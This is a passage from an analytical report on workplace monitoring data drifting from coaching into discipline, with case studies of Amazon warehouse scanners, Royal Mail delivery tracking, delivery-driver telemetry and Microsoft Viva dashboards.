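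### Using these designs in other workplaces

A call centre could copy much of the flight data programme. Recordings would go to a separate coaching office, where a coach chosen by the staff could see the callers' handlers by name for a week. Team leaders would see only totals. If the employer wanted to appraise staff on their calls, it would use a different sample and tell them it was doing so.

AT&T's 2018 letter with its union similarly barred discipline based on calls reviewed in process monitoring. But the company could still give an employee's results to her supervisor for coaching, which a gatekeeper would have prevented.

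Using a gatekeeper would take more staff time in a call centre than at an airline. An airline's gatekeeper calls only a few crews, and IFALPA warns that calling too often would make the calls less valuable. A call-centre coach has to talk to everybody, and coaching 200 workers for an hour a month each is more than one full-time job. Totals are also less useful for coaching, because they can show that many workers misunderstand the new refund rules but not which worker keeps interrupting customers.

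Airlines can more easily give up flight data as evidence against pilots because they have other ways to find out who flies badly. ALPA points out that Canadian pilots undergo training and checks by other pilots every year. A call centre that stopped judging workers on their coached calls would need some equivalent, such as a few announced assessments. Workers would probably behave better than usual during these assessments, as pilots presumably do during their checks.

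Unions and regulators make it easier to enforce airlines' promise not to use flight data against pilots. In a letter to the FAA, Jangelis (2026), the safety chair of ALPA, supported continued federal review of existing programmes and said the plans airlines submit help build pilots' trust. Few office workers have a regulator that approves their employer's feedback system, or a union that can shut it down. Their employer also has less to fear from hidden mistakes, which are more likely to lose a customer than to cause a crash.

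Strong unions, a regulator and a shared fear of accidents do not guarantee this kind of protection. American railways have all three, but their managers can still watch the recordings. Airlines and pilots also had to agree to value learning about mistakes over punishing the people who made them, and to give the pilots' names to someone the pilots trusted.

An employer without a union could still adopt a yearly audit like the tax agency's. An outside auditor who read only the appraisals would, like TIGTA, have difficulty detecting whether coaching scores had influenced them without being mentioned. Checking who had opened the coaching records would help, since a manager who has never seen a worker's scores cannot easily use them against that worker.

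## Warehouses: from tracking goods to rating workers, 2000s to today

A warehouse with millions of items needs a record of where each one was put. When a worker shelves an item, she scans its barcode and then the shelf's, so the system can later send a colleague to the right place. She is signed in to the scanner, which timestamps every scan, so the same data also records her work.

Airlines let only a gatekeeper connect flight data to a pilot. In Amazon's French warehouses, by contrast, line managers could see each worker's figures in real time, and the company kept all the figures for 31 days, according to *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32m fine against Amazon France Logistique*, a commentary by the law firm BCLP.

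### From a scan to a warning

The CNIL, France's data-protection authority, investigated how Amazon used the scans. Its *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that the company turned them into figures on each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity. The main productivity figure was the number of items handled per hour. One quality measure recorded an error when a worker stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the principle that very fast scanning led to mistakes. The system measured inactivity by the gaps between scans and flagged any gap of ten minutes or more.

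Suppose a worker scans 600 items in a shift with eight hours of working time after breaks. Her rate is 600 ÷ 8, or 75 items an hour. If the target is 80, she is at 94 per cent of it, and her manager may warn her for being slow. But her record also shows four 12-minute gaps between scans, or 48 minutes in all. If her employer subtracts the gaps from her working time, her rate is 600 ÷ 7.2, or about 83 items an hour, which is above the target, but she has 48 minutes of idle time to explain. If the employer leaves the gaps in her working time and also counts them as idle time, she can get two warnings for the same 48 minutes.

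The scans do not show why a gap occurred. The conveyor may have stopped, the worker's scanner may have run out of power, or she may have been looking at her phone. A pilot can explain an odd reading to a gatekeeper, but a warehouse worker usually has to explain a gap to the manager who can issue a warning.

The employer also has to choose a target. It can set a fixed number, perhaps based on workers' rates in previous months, or it can compare workers with one another. A warehouse that warns the slowest 5 per cent of its 400 workers each week will issue 20 warnings even if everyone works a tenth faster than the week before. A worker can escape a warning only by overtaking a colleague, who may then get one instead.

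Galen Zavala Sherby, who works at an Amazon delivery station in the United States, said that the company constantly punished the slowest 5 per cent of its workforce, according to a student newspaper article, *Amazon workers in coventry* (Redman, 2026). One worker's account is weak evidence of a company-wide policy, but researchers have also found that colleagues affect the expected pace in Britain. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford, found that people on fixed-term contracts at Amazon's British warehouses seemed to be under more pressure to meet targets, and that those hoping for permanent jobs worked at a pace that raised expectations for everybody else.

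### Time off task at Amazon

Amazon calls gaps in scanning "time off task". In June 2021 Dave Clark, who then ran the company's consumer business, said that the main goal of measuring them was to find out whether workers had problems with their tools, and the secondary goal was to identify underperforming workers. The main goal is sensible, since a gap can lead a manager to a jammed conveyor or a broken printer, and fixing it helps the worker.

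By then Amazon had been dismissing workers based on their productivity records for years. A former worker at a Baltimore warehouse had complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that investigates claims that employers have punished workers for acting together. Amazon's lawyer replied in a letter that the worker had been dismissed for low productivity. According to the letter, the company's system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals over productivity or quality without input from supervisors.

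Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, roughly one for every eight of the warehouse's approximately 2,500 full-time jobs. When the letter became public in 2019, Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed anyone. It said supervisors could override the system, and that it always gave people coaching and more training before dismissing them.

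The letter and the denial can both be true if the software prepares the notice and a manager can stop it. How well this protects workers depends on how often managers stop notices. Letting a notice through is easier than cancelling it, because a manager who cancels has to justify the exception, perhaps to a boss who is watching the warehouse's overall rate. The coaching that Amazon described was also part of the disciplinary process. As with AT&T's call sampling, a record of failed coaching helps the employer show that it gave the worker a fair chance.

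Papers from a later labour board case about a warehouse on Staten Island, New York, give thresholds for time off task. A worker could get a written warning for a total of 30 minutes in one day, and could be fired for a total of two hours in one day or for reaching 30 minutes on three separate days within a year. Under these rules, the worker in the example above could have received a written warning for her 48 minutes, unless she could explain enough of them.

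Clark also announced in 2021 that Amazon would average time off task over a longer period, which he presented as a return to the programme's original intent. Suppose one worker has 45 minutes of gaps on a day when her equipment fails and five minutes on each of her next nine shifts. She would break a daily limit of 30 minutes, but her average would be only nine minutes. A colleague with 25 minutes of gaps on every shift would never break the daily limit, though he spends far more time off task overall. Averaging treats both workers more sensibly, but Amazon could still use the average to discipline either of them, and it would still have to ask why the gaps occurred.

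### Which parts of Amazon's system count as drift

The labour board papers contain plenty of evidence that Amazon used its records to evaluate workers. A case of drift also needs evidence that the records first had a different purpose, and that evidence is thin. Clark described the purpose of time off task after the Baltimore dismissals, and even then included finding underperformers. An executive's reference in 2021 to the "original intent" does not establish what Amazon told workers when it introduced the measure. Time off task would be a clear case of drift if there were an early document in which Amazon said that managers would use the gaps only to find faulty equipment.

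The hourly rates seem designed to evaluate workers. In France, Amazon used the scanner figures to assess workers each week as well as to train them and plan shifts. In Britain, its system is called ADAPT, short for "associate development and performance tracker", according to Curling and Gearing in *At the Fulfilment Centre* ("associate" is Amazon's word for a worker). The name is weak evidence of how managers use the system, but it gave workers little reason to think the system was only for their development.

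Any warehouse needs the scans to keep track of its stock. Reusing them to rate workers, as managers at the American bank did with their computer logs, would be drift if the employer had told workers that the scans were only for tracking stock. British Columbia Telephone made a similar commitment about its cash registers, and a warehouse union could ask for one too.

Whether an employer ties gaps to workstations or to workers also helps show whether it measures them mainly to find faulty tools. To find faults, it needs to know which workstation stopped and when, but not normally who was standing there. If 30 people have long gaps at the same packing station in a week, the station needs repair. An employer that sorted the gaps by station and removed the names would still find most of the faults, and could send somebody to ask about the rest. Amazon's thresholds on Staten Island applied to individual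 workers, so they served the purpose that Clark placed second.

### A month of detailed data in France

On 27 December 2023 the CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. It accepted that Amazon's heavy workload and demanding targets could justify using scanners to run its warehouses, but it objected to three of the scanner signals and to how much data the company kept.

The regulator considered separately what data Amazon needed for each purpose, which makes its decision useful for judging coaching tools. A supervisor who wants to help a struggling worker, or move her to a busier task, can use the real-time data. The CNIL thought the supervisor might also need selected totals, such as weekly ones, but not every detail of the worker's quality and productivity over the past month. For appraisal, planning and training, it similarly considered weekly statistics on each worker sufficient.

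If a warehouse kept only weekly totals, a supervisor could still see that a worker's rate had fallen from 80 items an hour to 72 and ask whether she needed help. He could not go back three weeks and find the 14 minutes after lunch on a Tuesday when she had scanned nothing. Such old details rarely help a coach, because the worker has probably forgotten what happened, but they are more useful to a manager who has already decided to get rid of her.

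Amazon disagreed with the decision. A spokesperson said warehouse management systems were "industry standard" and necessary for safety, quality, efficiency and processing parcels on time, according to Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for ‘Intrusive’ Staff Surveillance* (2024). The company then appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court.

On 23 December 2025, the court cut the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of administrative courts, the signals were lawful, but keeping the indicators indiscriminately for 31 days for a variety of purposes was not. The table compares the two decisions.

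| Practice | CNIL, 2023 | Council of State, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging an item stored less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Flagging ten minutes or more without a scan | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Flagging shorter gaps, of one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Keeping all the indicators for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive |

The CNIL and the court partly disagreed about what the signals did. The CNIL thought the signals for gaps let Amazon monitor every interruption, however short, and might require workers to justify any of them. The court found that the signal for shorter gaps covered only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*. It also found that the 1.25-second signal was meant to catch storage errors and did not require anyone to work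 at a particular speed. This is a fair description of that signal, but a worker who slows down to avoid it still has to worry about their hourly rate.

Commentators had read the original decision more broadly. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* took it to mean that Amazon's surveillance of warehouse workers was illegitimate under European data-protection law. After the appeal, that reading is too broad. An employer in France can track gaps in real time and use them to appraise workers, provided it keeps no more data than it needs.

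The part of the decision that was upheld requires the employer to justify how long it keeps each indicator. Amazon could not show why it needed each one for the full 31 days, and the court said the company had shown "serious negligence". Amazon might still keep a few figures for a month if it could give a good reason for each, but it could not keep everything in case a manager wanted it later.

This result differs from the arbitration in Alberta, where Legal Aid could keep call recordings for 30 days but the arbitrator also restricted how the agency used them. Amazon's managers had a month of continuous statistics on everyone and used them for coaching, reassignment, planning and appraisal. A time limit is easier to defend when the employer has also limited who can use the data and for what.

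The CNIL also found that until April 2020 Amazon had not made sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before it began collecting their data. Amazon did not contest this finding on appeal. Temporary workers who hoped for permanent jobs, like those in Fairwork's British study, had particular reason to care how managers would use the figures.

### Continuous scanning in Germany

The data-protection commissioner for Lower Saxony had tried to stop the tracking itself. She barred Amazon from continuously collecting and processing up-to-the-minute data on the quality and quantity of workers' output at its warehouse in Winsen, near Hamburg. Handheld scanners there recorded the steps of each person's work, as DFN (2023), the German research network, explained in a podcast on the case.

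The administrative court in Hannover lifted the order on 9 February 2023. It accepted that Amazon needed the data to manage the flow of goods, to decide who needed training, and to have an objective basis for feedback and personnel decisions. It also took into account that the monitoring was done openly and covered workers' performance but not their private lives.

The commissioner, Barbara Thiel, still disagreed. The next day, in LfD Niedersachsen's *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023), she argued that the pressure on workers to conform and perform should outweigh the company's economic interests. Her office appealed with the court's permission, according to Correctiv's *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon*. The Hannover decision therefore carries less weight than the one from France's highest administrative court.

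The rulings differ partly because the regulators had asked for different things. Thiel's order targeted continuous collection itself, and a court that considered it necessary for running the warehouse had good reason to lift the order. The CNIL had listed separate breaches, so the Council of State could reject its findings on the signals and uphold the one on storage.

The German court and the French regulator also asked different questions about appraisal. The court in Hannover counted the value of objective figures in favour of collecting the data. The CNIL agreed that Amazon could appraise its workers, but asked how much detail this required. The two positions are compatible, because a weekly rate is just as objective as a minute-by-minute record and reveals much less.

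France and Germany did not have to reach the same answer. The European Data Protection Board's summary *Employee monitoring* (2024) lists the French decision as a national case, and German law at the time had its own provision on employees' data. Thiel and the Hannover court did agree that Germany's parliament needed to write clearer rules.

Since the French appeal, the French and German positions have been closer than the original decisions suggested. Both courts let Amazon follow workers' scans in real time, and neither stopped it from using scanner data to judge them. The Hannover court valued having an objective basis for these judgements, but an hourly rate is objective only in a limited sense. A worker who spends the week lifting bags of dog food will scan fewer items than one who handles phone cases, so comparing their rates is unfair unless someone adjusts for the difference in items.

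### American laws on warehouse quotas

American states have mostly treated the same figures as a safety issue. Curling and Gearing cite a Washington Post analysis that found 5.9 serious incidents for every 200,000 hours worked at Amazon's American warehouses in 2020, nearly double the rate at other companies' warehouses. The comparison does not prove that targets caused the difference, but legislators worried that workers were skipping breaks and taking risks to keep up.

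California's law, which took effect in January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota that applies to her, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and what may happen if she falls short. The quota may not prevent her from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. If she believes it does, she can request a copy of the quota and the last 90 days of data on her own work speed. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

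These laws make targets visible and also restrict the use of tracking data to evaluate workers, but only in certain cases. A California employer may not punish a worker for missing a quota that it never disclosed, or one that left her no time for her breaks. If it has told her that the target is 80 items an hour, and 80 is achievable with breaks, it can dismiss her for managing 75, even if it originally collected the scans to track stock.

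In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. The commissioner said Amazon had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas and judged workers over a long period by comparing them with others at their site.

Such a system is hard for a worker to follow because it compares her with her colleagues. If her employer warns the slowest 5 per cent, nobody can tell her in the morning how many items she must handle by the evening to avoid a warning, because that depends on how fast everyone else works. The commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, said that the law existed to prevent this kind of system. An employer could at least publish the rate that would have avoided a warning the previous week. If Amazon's argument succeeded, other employers could avoid the duty to disclose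 their quotas by ranking workers instead of setting a number.

A worker's right to 90 days of data also conflicts somewhat with the French ruling. She may need three months of figures to show that her rate fell only when her manager moved her to heavier goods, but the employer can search the same figures for reasons to dismiss her. Keeping weekly totals and deleting the minute-by-minute record would help with both problems, although she would lose the evidence that a particular gap came from a broken conveyor. The employer could preserve that evidence by recording the reason for a gap when she reports it.

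### Scoring warehouses for union risk

*How Amazon Busts Unions, in Its Own Words* (2026), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, reports another use of information from workers, based on documents Amazon disclosed in a British Columbia labour case involving the Canadian union Unifor. The documents describe Atlas, an AI tool that forecasts how likely workers at each warehouse are to form a union, hold a sit-in or take other disruptive action.

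In October, Breese (2026) reported in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses*, an article for the news site openDemocracy, that Atlas uses "hundreds of data points". They include Reddit posts, employees' answers to internal feedback surveys, and information about the workplace and earlier industrial action. Atlas gives each warehouse a score from 100 to 900, with lower scores meaning higher risk. Amazon then sorts the warehouses into five tiers, from Tier 5, where it sees no immediate risk, to Tier 1, where it considers action imminent. Managers can use the tiers when deciding on staffing and other measures.

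The documents put 16 warehouses in the United States, Canada and Britain in Tier 1. The two in Britain are in Sutton Coldfield and Coventry. In Coventry, the GMB union lost a vote on recognition by 28 votes in July 2024, so even without a sophisticated model, an employer could have seen that workers there might try again.

Amazon denied that Atlas was surveillance of individuals. It said the tool covered only activity across a site or building, used no personal data, and did not track opinions or union membership. The company said it used Atlas to see where workers needed more support and to deal with the problems they raised. The GMB called the tools "Orwellian", according to Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026). Michael Newman, a lawyer at Leigh Day, told Breese that the documents contradicted Amazon's earlier assurances that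 it did not try to stop workers from joining a union, because their guidance to leaders was that higher scores are "better".

If Amazon's description is accurate, Atlas does not rate individual workers, so it is not a case of drift. But it does show a limit to the protection that group figures give workers. In Tempe, they protected the telephone operators by hiding which ones were slow. An employer trying to prevent a union does not need to identify individuals, because workers unionize as a group, and it can use a score for the whole building to decide where to send its managers.

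The feedback surveys raise a problem closer to the one with coaching records. A worker who writes that her supervisor is unfair presumably hopes somebody will deal with the supervisor. Her answer may lead to that, but it may also help move her warehouse into a tier where the company prepares to resist a union. Amazon can reasonably say that dealing with complaints is a legitimate way to make a union less attractive. However, satisfied workers and workers who are afraid to complain may give similar answers, and a model that relies on those answers could give both groups a high score.

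## Postal and delivery rounds: tracking data in conduct cases, 2010s to today

Postal workers and delivery drivers spend most of the day out of their managers' sight, whereas a warehouse supervisor can walk over to a worker who has stopped scanning and ask what is wrong. Before satellite tracking, managers of postal and delivery rounds knew only when workers left, when they came back and which parcels they had scanned at the door.

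Royal Mail, which delivers letters and parcels throughout the United Kingdom, began collecting more tracking data on its delivery rounds in 2017. In 2018 it agreed in writing with the Communication Workers Union (CWU) not to use the data to discipline anyone. In 2023 its chief executive told Parliament under oath that managers had used the data in 16 recent disciplinary cases. Few other cases of a feedback tool being turned to evaluation include both a written promise and an admission from the head of the company.

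### What Outdoor Actuals showed

Royal Mail's delivery workers scan parcels with a handheld computer (PDA). In 2017 the company wanted the device to log its position between scans too, to give customers more accurate delivery times. Royal Mail and CWU's *RM & CWU Joint Statement* (2017) set out a first trial of the new system, PDA Outdoor Actuals, on about 600 rounds at a time. The statement also presented the system as a benefit to workers, because managers who knew how long each round took could share out the work more fairly.

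The union had further reasons to cooperate. It was negotiating a shorter working week, and months of data could show where to take the first hour out of the rounds. There had also been years of arguments about "lapsing", in which an office runs fewer rounds than usual and shares the spare work among the people on the others. According to CWU (2018), the data could help settle whether this was fair.

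The day after a round, a manager could open a dashboard with a summary for the whole office and then look at the details of particular rounds, but she could not watch a round as it happened. The system logged when a worker left the building and returned, and drew the route on a map. After an update in 2019, the map also marked every place where the device had stayed still for more than a minute. By 2023 these marks were yellow dots, which were larger for longer stops.

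A dot shows where the device stood still, but the worker may have been elsewhere. If a nine-minute dot appears outside a block of flats, the worker may have been waiting for people to answer their doors, eating lunch, or delivering to all four floors with the PDA left in the van. The CWU listed meal breaks, traffic and unattended devices among the things the dots would help to identify.

### What Royal Mail promised

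In the 2017 statement, Royal Mail and the union agreed that the data was "not about catching people out". They also ruled out using the technology "in an inappropriate way, for conduct or capability purposes", meaning in cases of misbehaviour or poor performance. A manager could have argued that this wording allowed appropriate use in such cases. The planned reports would also show whether workers had followed the set delivery methods and taken their meal breaks correctly, and breaks are hard to check without looking at an individual worker's round.

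The national agreement of May 2018 was much clearer. In the passage that CWU quoted to its branches, the two sides confirmed that Royal Mail was not introducing the system to "track individuals or to be used for individual performance management", and that it would not enhance "the ability of managers, or the evidence available, to take disciplinary action". This goes further than a sole-basis clause or even a guidance-only clause, because coaching a worker about the speed of his round is arguably individual performance management.

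The union told members that the dashboard would not display data relating to an individual or an individual's route. But managers could open the details of a single round, and in an office where the same person usually walks the same streets, everyone knows whose round it is. Royal Mail had no equivalent of the gatekeeper who controls airline managers' access to flight data. It relied on managers to consider only workloads when they looked at a named colleague's stops.

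A year later the two sides agreed an addendum, which CWU (2019) described to its branches. Besides marking stops, it extended the trend data that managers could view from three weeks to more than 12 months. Longer records help with planning, since an office preparing for Christmas needs to know what happened the previous Christmas. But the update was also going to let managers filter old data by route, and planning does not require a year's history of one worker's round. By comparison, Amazon had to justify keeping detailed figures on French warehouse workers for 31 days.

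The CWU told branches that Royal Mail could launch new software "with or without agreement", so the union concentrated on negotiating safeguards. It secured promises about how the technology would be used and monthly national meetings to review how well managers were keeping them. Meanwhile, managers could see more through the equipment each year.

### The denial and the recall

Simon Thompson, Royal Mail's chief executive, appeared before MPs on the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee on 17 January 2023, during a long industrial dispute. He said he was not aware of any technology that told people to work more quickly, and that the company did not use the devices "in any form of penal way" when workers returned to the office (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Ian Lavery, a Labour MP, put it to him that managers hauled workers in to explain gaps in their deliveries. Thompson replied that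 this was not his understanding.

More than 1,000 emails followed, most from postal workers who doubted some of his answers. In an unusual step, the committee recalled him on 22 February, this time under oath, with the company's chairman and its operations development director.

The evidence at the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's second hearing (*Oral evidence*, 2023) included photographs from delivery offices. One showed a bar chart of how many minutes individual workers had stood still on 13 February, nine days before the hearing. Another, from the Medway Valley office in Kent, showed a whiteboard listing workers and their delivery speeds, with the words "don't get caught". A worker in Nottinghamshire wrote that managers were calling staff into the office daily over the data. A delivery office manager wrote that more senior managers asked for the names of slow workers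 to make sure repeated cases went to conduct proceedings.

Thompson accepted that the chart and the whiteboard broke company policy, and said he had visited Medway Valley himself. He also said that workers had completed 3.6 million rounds in the previous three months, and that he could find only 16 conduct cases in which managers had used the data as supporting evidence.

That is one case for every 225,000 rounds, but this rate doesn't show how often managers relied on tracking data in conduct cases. Almost every round ends without a conduct case, so the rate would have been tiny even if managers had used the data in every case they brought. A better measure would be the share of all conduct cases that relied on it. Thompson did not give the total number of conduct cases, but he described them as quite rare, so 16 could be a substantial part of them.

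The 16 cases also include only those in which someone cited the data. If a manager noticed a large dot, followed the worker the next day and caught him sitting in a café, the file might contain only the manager's own observation. The chart of standing times could also make a whole office hurry without leading to a case. The American tax inspectors who search written appraisals for forbidden figures can likewise miss uses of those figures that nobody wrote down.

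Thompson cited another safeguard. A manager who wanted the data for a conduct case had to ask a human resources professional, who decided whether to release it. This may have stopped some weak cases. But managers could already see the stops on the dashboard, so the safeguard only limited what they could put in a file. The procedure is also odd given the agreement that the data would not add to the evidence for discipline at all.

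Keith Williams, the chairman of Royal Mail's parent company, may have supplied the explanation. He said he had been "involved a little bit" in the agreement and recalled a promise that the data "would not be the sole source of information used for disciplinary purposes", which would be a sole-basis clause. If managers and HR staff remembered it the same way, they could have used the data as supporting evidence and honestly believed they were following the rules. The wording the union circulated in 2018 does not support his recollection, but five years later a busy manager was probably more likely to remember a rule of thumb than to look up the text.

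### Rogue managers or normal practice

Royal Mail argued that a few local managers had broken a clear policy. Ricky McAulay, the operations development director, pointed out that the committee had shown three pieces of evidence from a company with 1,250 delivery units. He and Thompson also cited a survey of 50,000 staff in which about 79 per cent said their manager treated them fairly, up seven points, even though many of them had been on strike. The result is respectable, but about 10,500 respondents did not say this, and the question was not about tracking.

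McAulay also described the proper use of the data. He said that, where necessary, it led to a conversation about why a stop had been excessively long, which the 2018 agreement covered. Thompson mentioned a duty of care towards somebody who might be stuck or missing breaks. Both are reasonable grounds for asking, and a worker whose road was closed would want to explain. But, like Amazon's warehouse workers, he has to explain himself to the manager who can start a case against him, and that manager could ask the same question whether friendly or hostile.

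In March 2023 the committee concluded that Royal Mail had used PDA data to track workers' speed and manage their performance, "both explicitly in disciplinary cases and as a tool by local managers" to discourage workers from stopping. Post & Parcel's *Royal Mail has systemically failed to deliver* reproduces this finding and the committee's view that Thompson had misled it, "whether intentionally or inadvertently". The MPs did not believe that such widespread errors could happen without management's direct or indirect approval, according to *Royal Mail referred to regulator over letter delivery* (Alan Jones, 2023). They asked the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data-protection law, to check whether Royal Mail had a legal basis for collecting and using the data. The company rejected the suggestion that it might have misled them.

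The finding that managers used the data against individuals is well supported, since Thompson confirmed the 16 cases and did not dispute the photographs. The finding that senior management approved is weaker because it rests largely on the number and spread of the emails, and the committee published only a small sample of them. The emails also covered sick pay and the company's treatment of letters, so the total does not show how many people complained about tracking. Managers also did not need an order to use the data this way, since they had every worker's stops on their screens each morning, and some said their bosses wanted to know why rounds were running late.

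### How the promise changed after 2023

Personnel Today reported that when Royal Mail and the union settled their dispute later in 2023, the company said it would use individual data only in a supportive way. By October the two sides were arguing again, over an app called My Performance. In *Unagreed Extension of My Performance App* (2023), CWU reminded managers of the guiding principle: "Individual data will be used for coaching purposes in a supportive manner". It told members to file grievances if they felt undue pressure, and offered to support local ballots for industrial action if Royal Mail kept refusing to change its position.

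In one respect, the principle gave workers less protection than they had in 2018, when Royal Mail promised not to use the tracking data for individual performance management. The hearings exposed a forbidden use of individual data, and the settlement that followed permitted a milder form of it. Royal Mail could now discuss workers' own figures with them, provided it did so supportively.

In the 2023 settlement, the two sides also envisaged technology that would feed attendance data to payroll, according to *RMG/CWU Business Recovery, Transformation and Growth Agreement*, a copy that the forum administrator POSTMAN posted for other postal workers. The system would not deduct contractual pay automatically, and any change to someone's pay would need a local manager's intervention.

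In June 2026 the union and Parcelforce, Royal Mail's express parcel business, agreed to introduce Outdoor Actuals at Parcelforce too. Parcelforce had lost its own similar system when it moved to Royal Mail's computers. Under CWU's *Agreed National Guidelines for the Deployment of PDA Outdoor Actuals in Parcelforce* (2026), a manager can go through the map with a driver after the round, which the union calls a visual debrief. The table shows how the stated purpose and the limits have changed.

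| Agreement | Main stated purpose | Limit on use against individuals |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 trial | Predicting delivery times, understanding workloads | No "catching people out"; no inappropriate use in conduct or capability cases |
| 2018 national agreement | Balancing workloads, planning a shorter week | No individual performance management; no disciplinary use; no added evidence |
| 2023 settlement | Supporting and coaching individuals | Individual data used supportively |
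| 2026 Parcelforce guidelines | "Primarily" coaching and feedback | No real-time tracking of performance; not deployed as a disciplinary tool |

The Parcelforce wording is looser than the 2018 text in two places. It covers only what Parcelforce is deploying the system for, whereas the earlier agreement covered what the system "will be used as", so the new wording leaves room for other uses later. It also omits the promise about "the evidence available", which most clearly ruled out the 16 conduct cases. The guidelines do require Parcelforce to follow the principles of the earlier Outdoor Actuals agreements, so the union could argue that the old promise still applies, but repeating it would have been safer.

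Royal Mail's 2026 pay agreement with the union also introduced a group reward, which pays staff extra when their delivery site exceeds its performance targets. Bonuses need not depend on any individual's figures. But if the targets depend on finishing rounds on time, both the manager and the slow worker's colleagues have a new reason to look for the largest dots when their site is just short of a target.

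### Custodians at Openreach

The same union negotiated a different arrangement in 2018 at Openreach, which maintains most of Britain's telephone and broadband lines. Under the terms in CWU's *Openreach Service Delivery Performance* (2018), central planning teams hold individual performance data as "custodians" and send reports to managers. They release data on an individual only if the request passes a "quality gate", a set of conditions that the company and the union agreed.

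If Openreach suspects misconduct or a safety breach, it can release the data, but the data cannot be the sole basis of an investigation. This limit applies earlier than most such clauses, which restrict the punishment but not the opening of an investigation. The custodians work for Openreach, so they are less independent than a pilot chosen by the union, but a manager still has to ask them for the data and give a reason. At Royal Mail the manager only had to open the dashboard, and HR became involved after he had decided to bring a case.

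### Sole-basis rules at UPS and the US Postal Service

American delivery unions have accepted the kind of rule that Williams thought Royal Mail had. Under the Teamsters' national contract with the parcel company UPS, UPS cannot dismiss a driver solely because of satellite tracking data unless the driver was dishonest. Dishonesty here means an act or omission intended to defraud the company. For other offences, UPS needs direct observation or other corroborating evidence to dismiss a driver.

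The exception matters because managers can describe many unexplained stops as dishonest. Suppose a van stands in a supermarket car park for 25 minutes while the driver's record shows him working. The tracking data can be enough to dismiss him if he was dishonestly hiding a break to get paid for it, but not if he forgot to log his lunch. As with flight data, the readings alone can't show which it was. The rule also applies only to dismissal, so by itself it would not stop a manager from giving him a warning.

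The US Postal Service and its letter carriers' union reached a similar compromise in 2002 over barcodes that carriers scan at points along their routes. The scan times cannot be the sole basis for discipline, but either side can use them with other records to support or challenge it. This can help a carrier whose supervisor accuses her of disappearing for half an hour, since a scan made during that time may disprove the accusation. Under a complete ban, she might not be able to use that scan. Her scanner can now also show how long she has been stationary, which gives both sides more to argue about because a stop on a map, unlike a completed scan, needs an explanation.

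### Cameras and coaching in the van

An employer has a stronger reason to act on a record of someone's driving than of their walking pace, because a driver who reads messages at the wheel may kill somebody, whereas a slow postal worker delays some letters.

At Swindon, Royal Mail tested vehicles with cameras facing forwards and backwards and a system that warned drivers aloud about hazards. According to CWU's *Telemetry Deployment Principles*, 70 per cent of drivers improved, and collisions fell from 20 one year to two the next. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance alone. But the trial apparently had no comparison group, so some of the drop could have come from less driving, different vehicles or a return to normal after an unusually bad year. The drivers also knew that cameras were recording the road.

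The figures do not show whether managers needed to see any of the data. A spoken warning that a driver is too close to the car in front helps him at once, even if the system stores nothing. If most of the benefit comes from these warnings, an employer could get it without giving anyone a file on each driver, but the file matters if the benefit comes from later conversations with managers. A trial could separate the two effects by giving some drivers only the warnings and others the warnings plus a weekly talk with a manager.

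Drivers for Amazon's delivery contractors in the United States have used Mentor, a phone app that scores them on things such as speeding, hard braking and handling the phone. Amazon presented it as a safety tool, but it also used the scores to rate the contractors, whose bonuses depended partly on those ratings. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child may therefore cost her employer money, unless somebody checks what happened. In 2021 Amazon began adding cameras that film both the road and the driver, which make such a check possible but also record everything else she does in the cab.

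This arrangement would count as drift from coaching to evaluation only if Amazon had told drivers that the scores were purely for coaching. But the line between the two was never very clear to the drivers. Amazon did not have to discipline drivers itself, because a contractor that had lost a bonus could work out which drivers to talk to or stop employing.

A fleet could instead let only its driving coaches, not line managers, open the video. But it cannot ignore a known danger, so a coach who sees a driver typing on a phone in traffic needs the power to stop him from driving that day.

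The fleet can stop him from driving without punishing him. It could give him other work on full pay until he has retrained, and keep the clip out of his disciplinary file unless he does it again. Managers and unions could also agree beforehand on a short list of acts the coach must report, such as holding a phone or driving drunk. A vaguer category, such as "unsafe driving", could cover every hard brake, and drivers would soon treat the coach as another supervisor. A coach-only rule also has to cover collisions, when the police, insurers and injured people may want the recording.

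Royal Mail and the CWU have yet to settle these questions for their vans. The company began installing the new system in November 2025 and expected to take up to two years to fit every vehicle. Until then, the existing agreements on vehicle tracking and cameras apply, and a joint working group is to discuss which data the system sends to managers automatically. Talks on a single new agreement need not start until six months after the last van has its cameras. The two sides have also kept the installation separate from their negotiations over using data to set My Performance targets, so they have not agreed whether driving data can count towards those targets.

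## Office software: private dashboards, group reports and named data, 2015 to 2026

Office workers' email, calendar and chat programs record who sent each message, when, and who met whom, because they need this information to deliver messages and book rooms. In 2015 Microsoft began offering workers a personal report based on such records. It later named the report MyAnalytics and then made it part of Viva Insights. The report showed a worker, for example, how many hours she had spent in meetings that week and how much time she had left for uninterrupted work.

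Royal Mail's managers could see every worker's stops and had promised to use this information only for certain purposes. Microsoft gave managers no way to open a worker's personal report, so it did not have to rely on a promise like that.

### Reports that only the worker can open

Microsoft promises each worker on its Viva privacy page that "only you can view" the insights it draws from their emails, meetings, calls and chats. The employer's administrator can turn these insights off for one person or everyone, but doing so does not give the worker's manager access to them.

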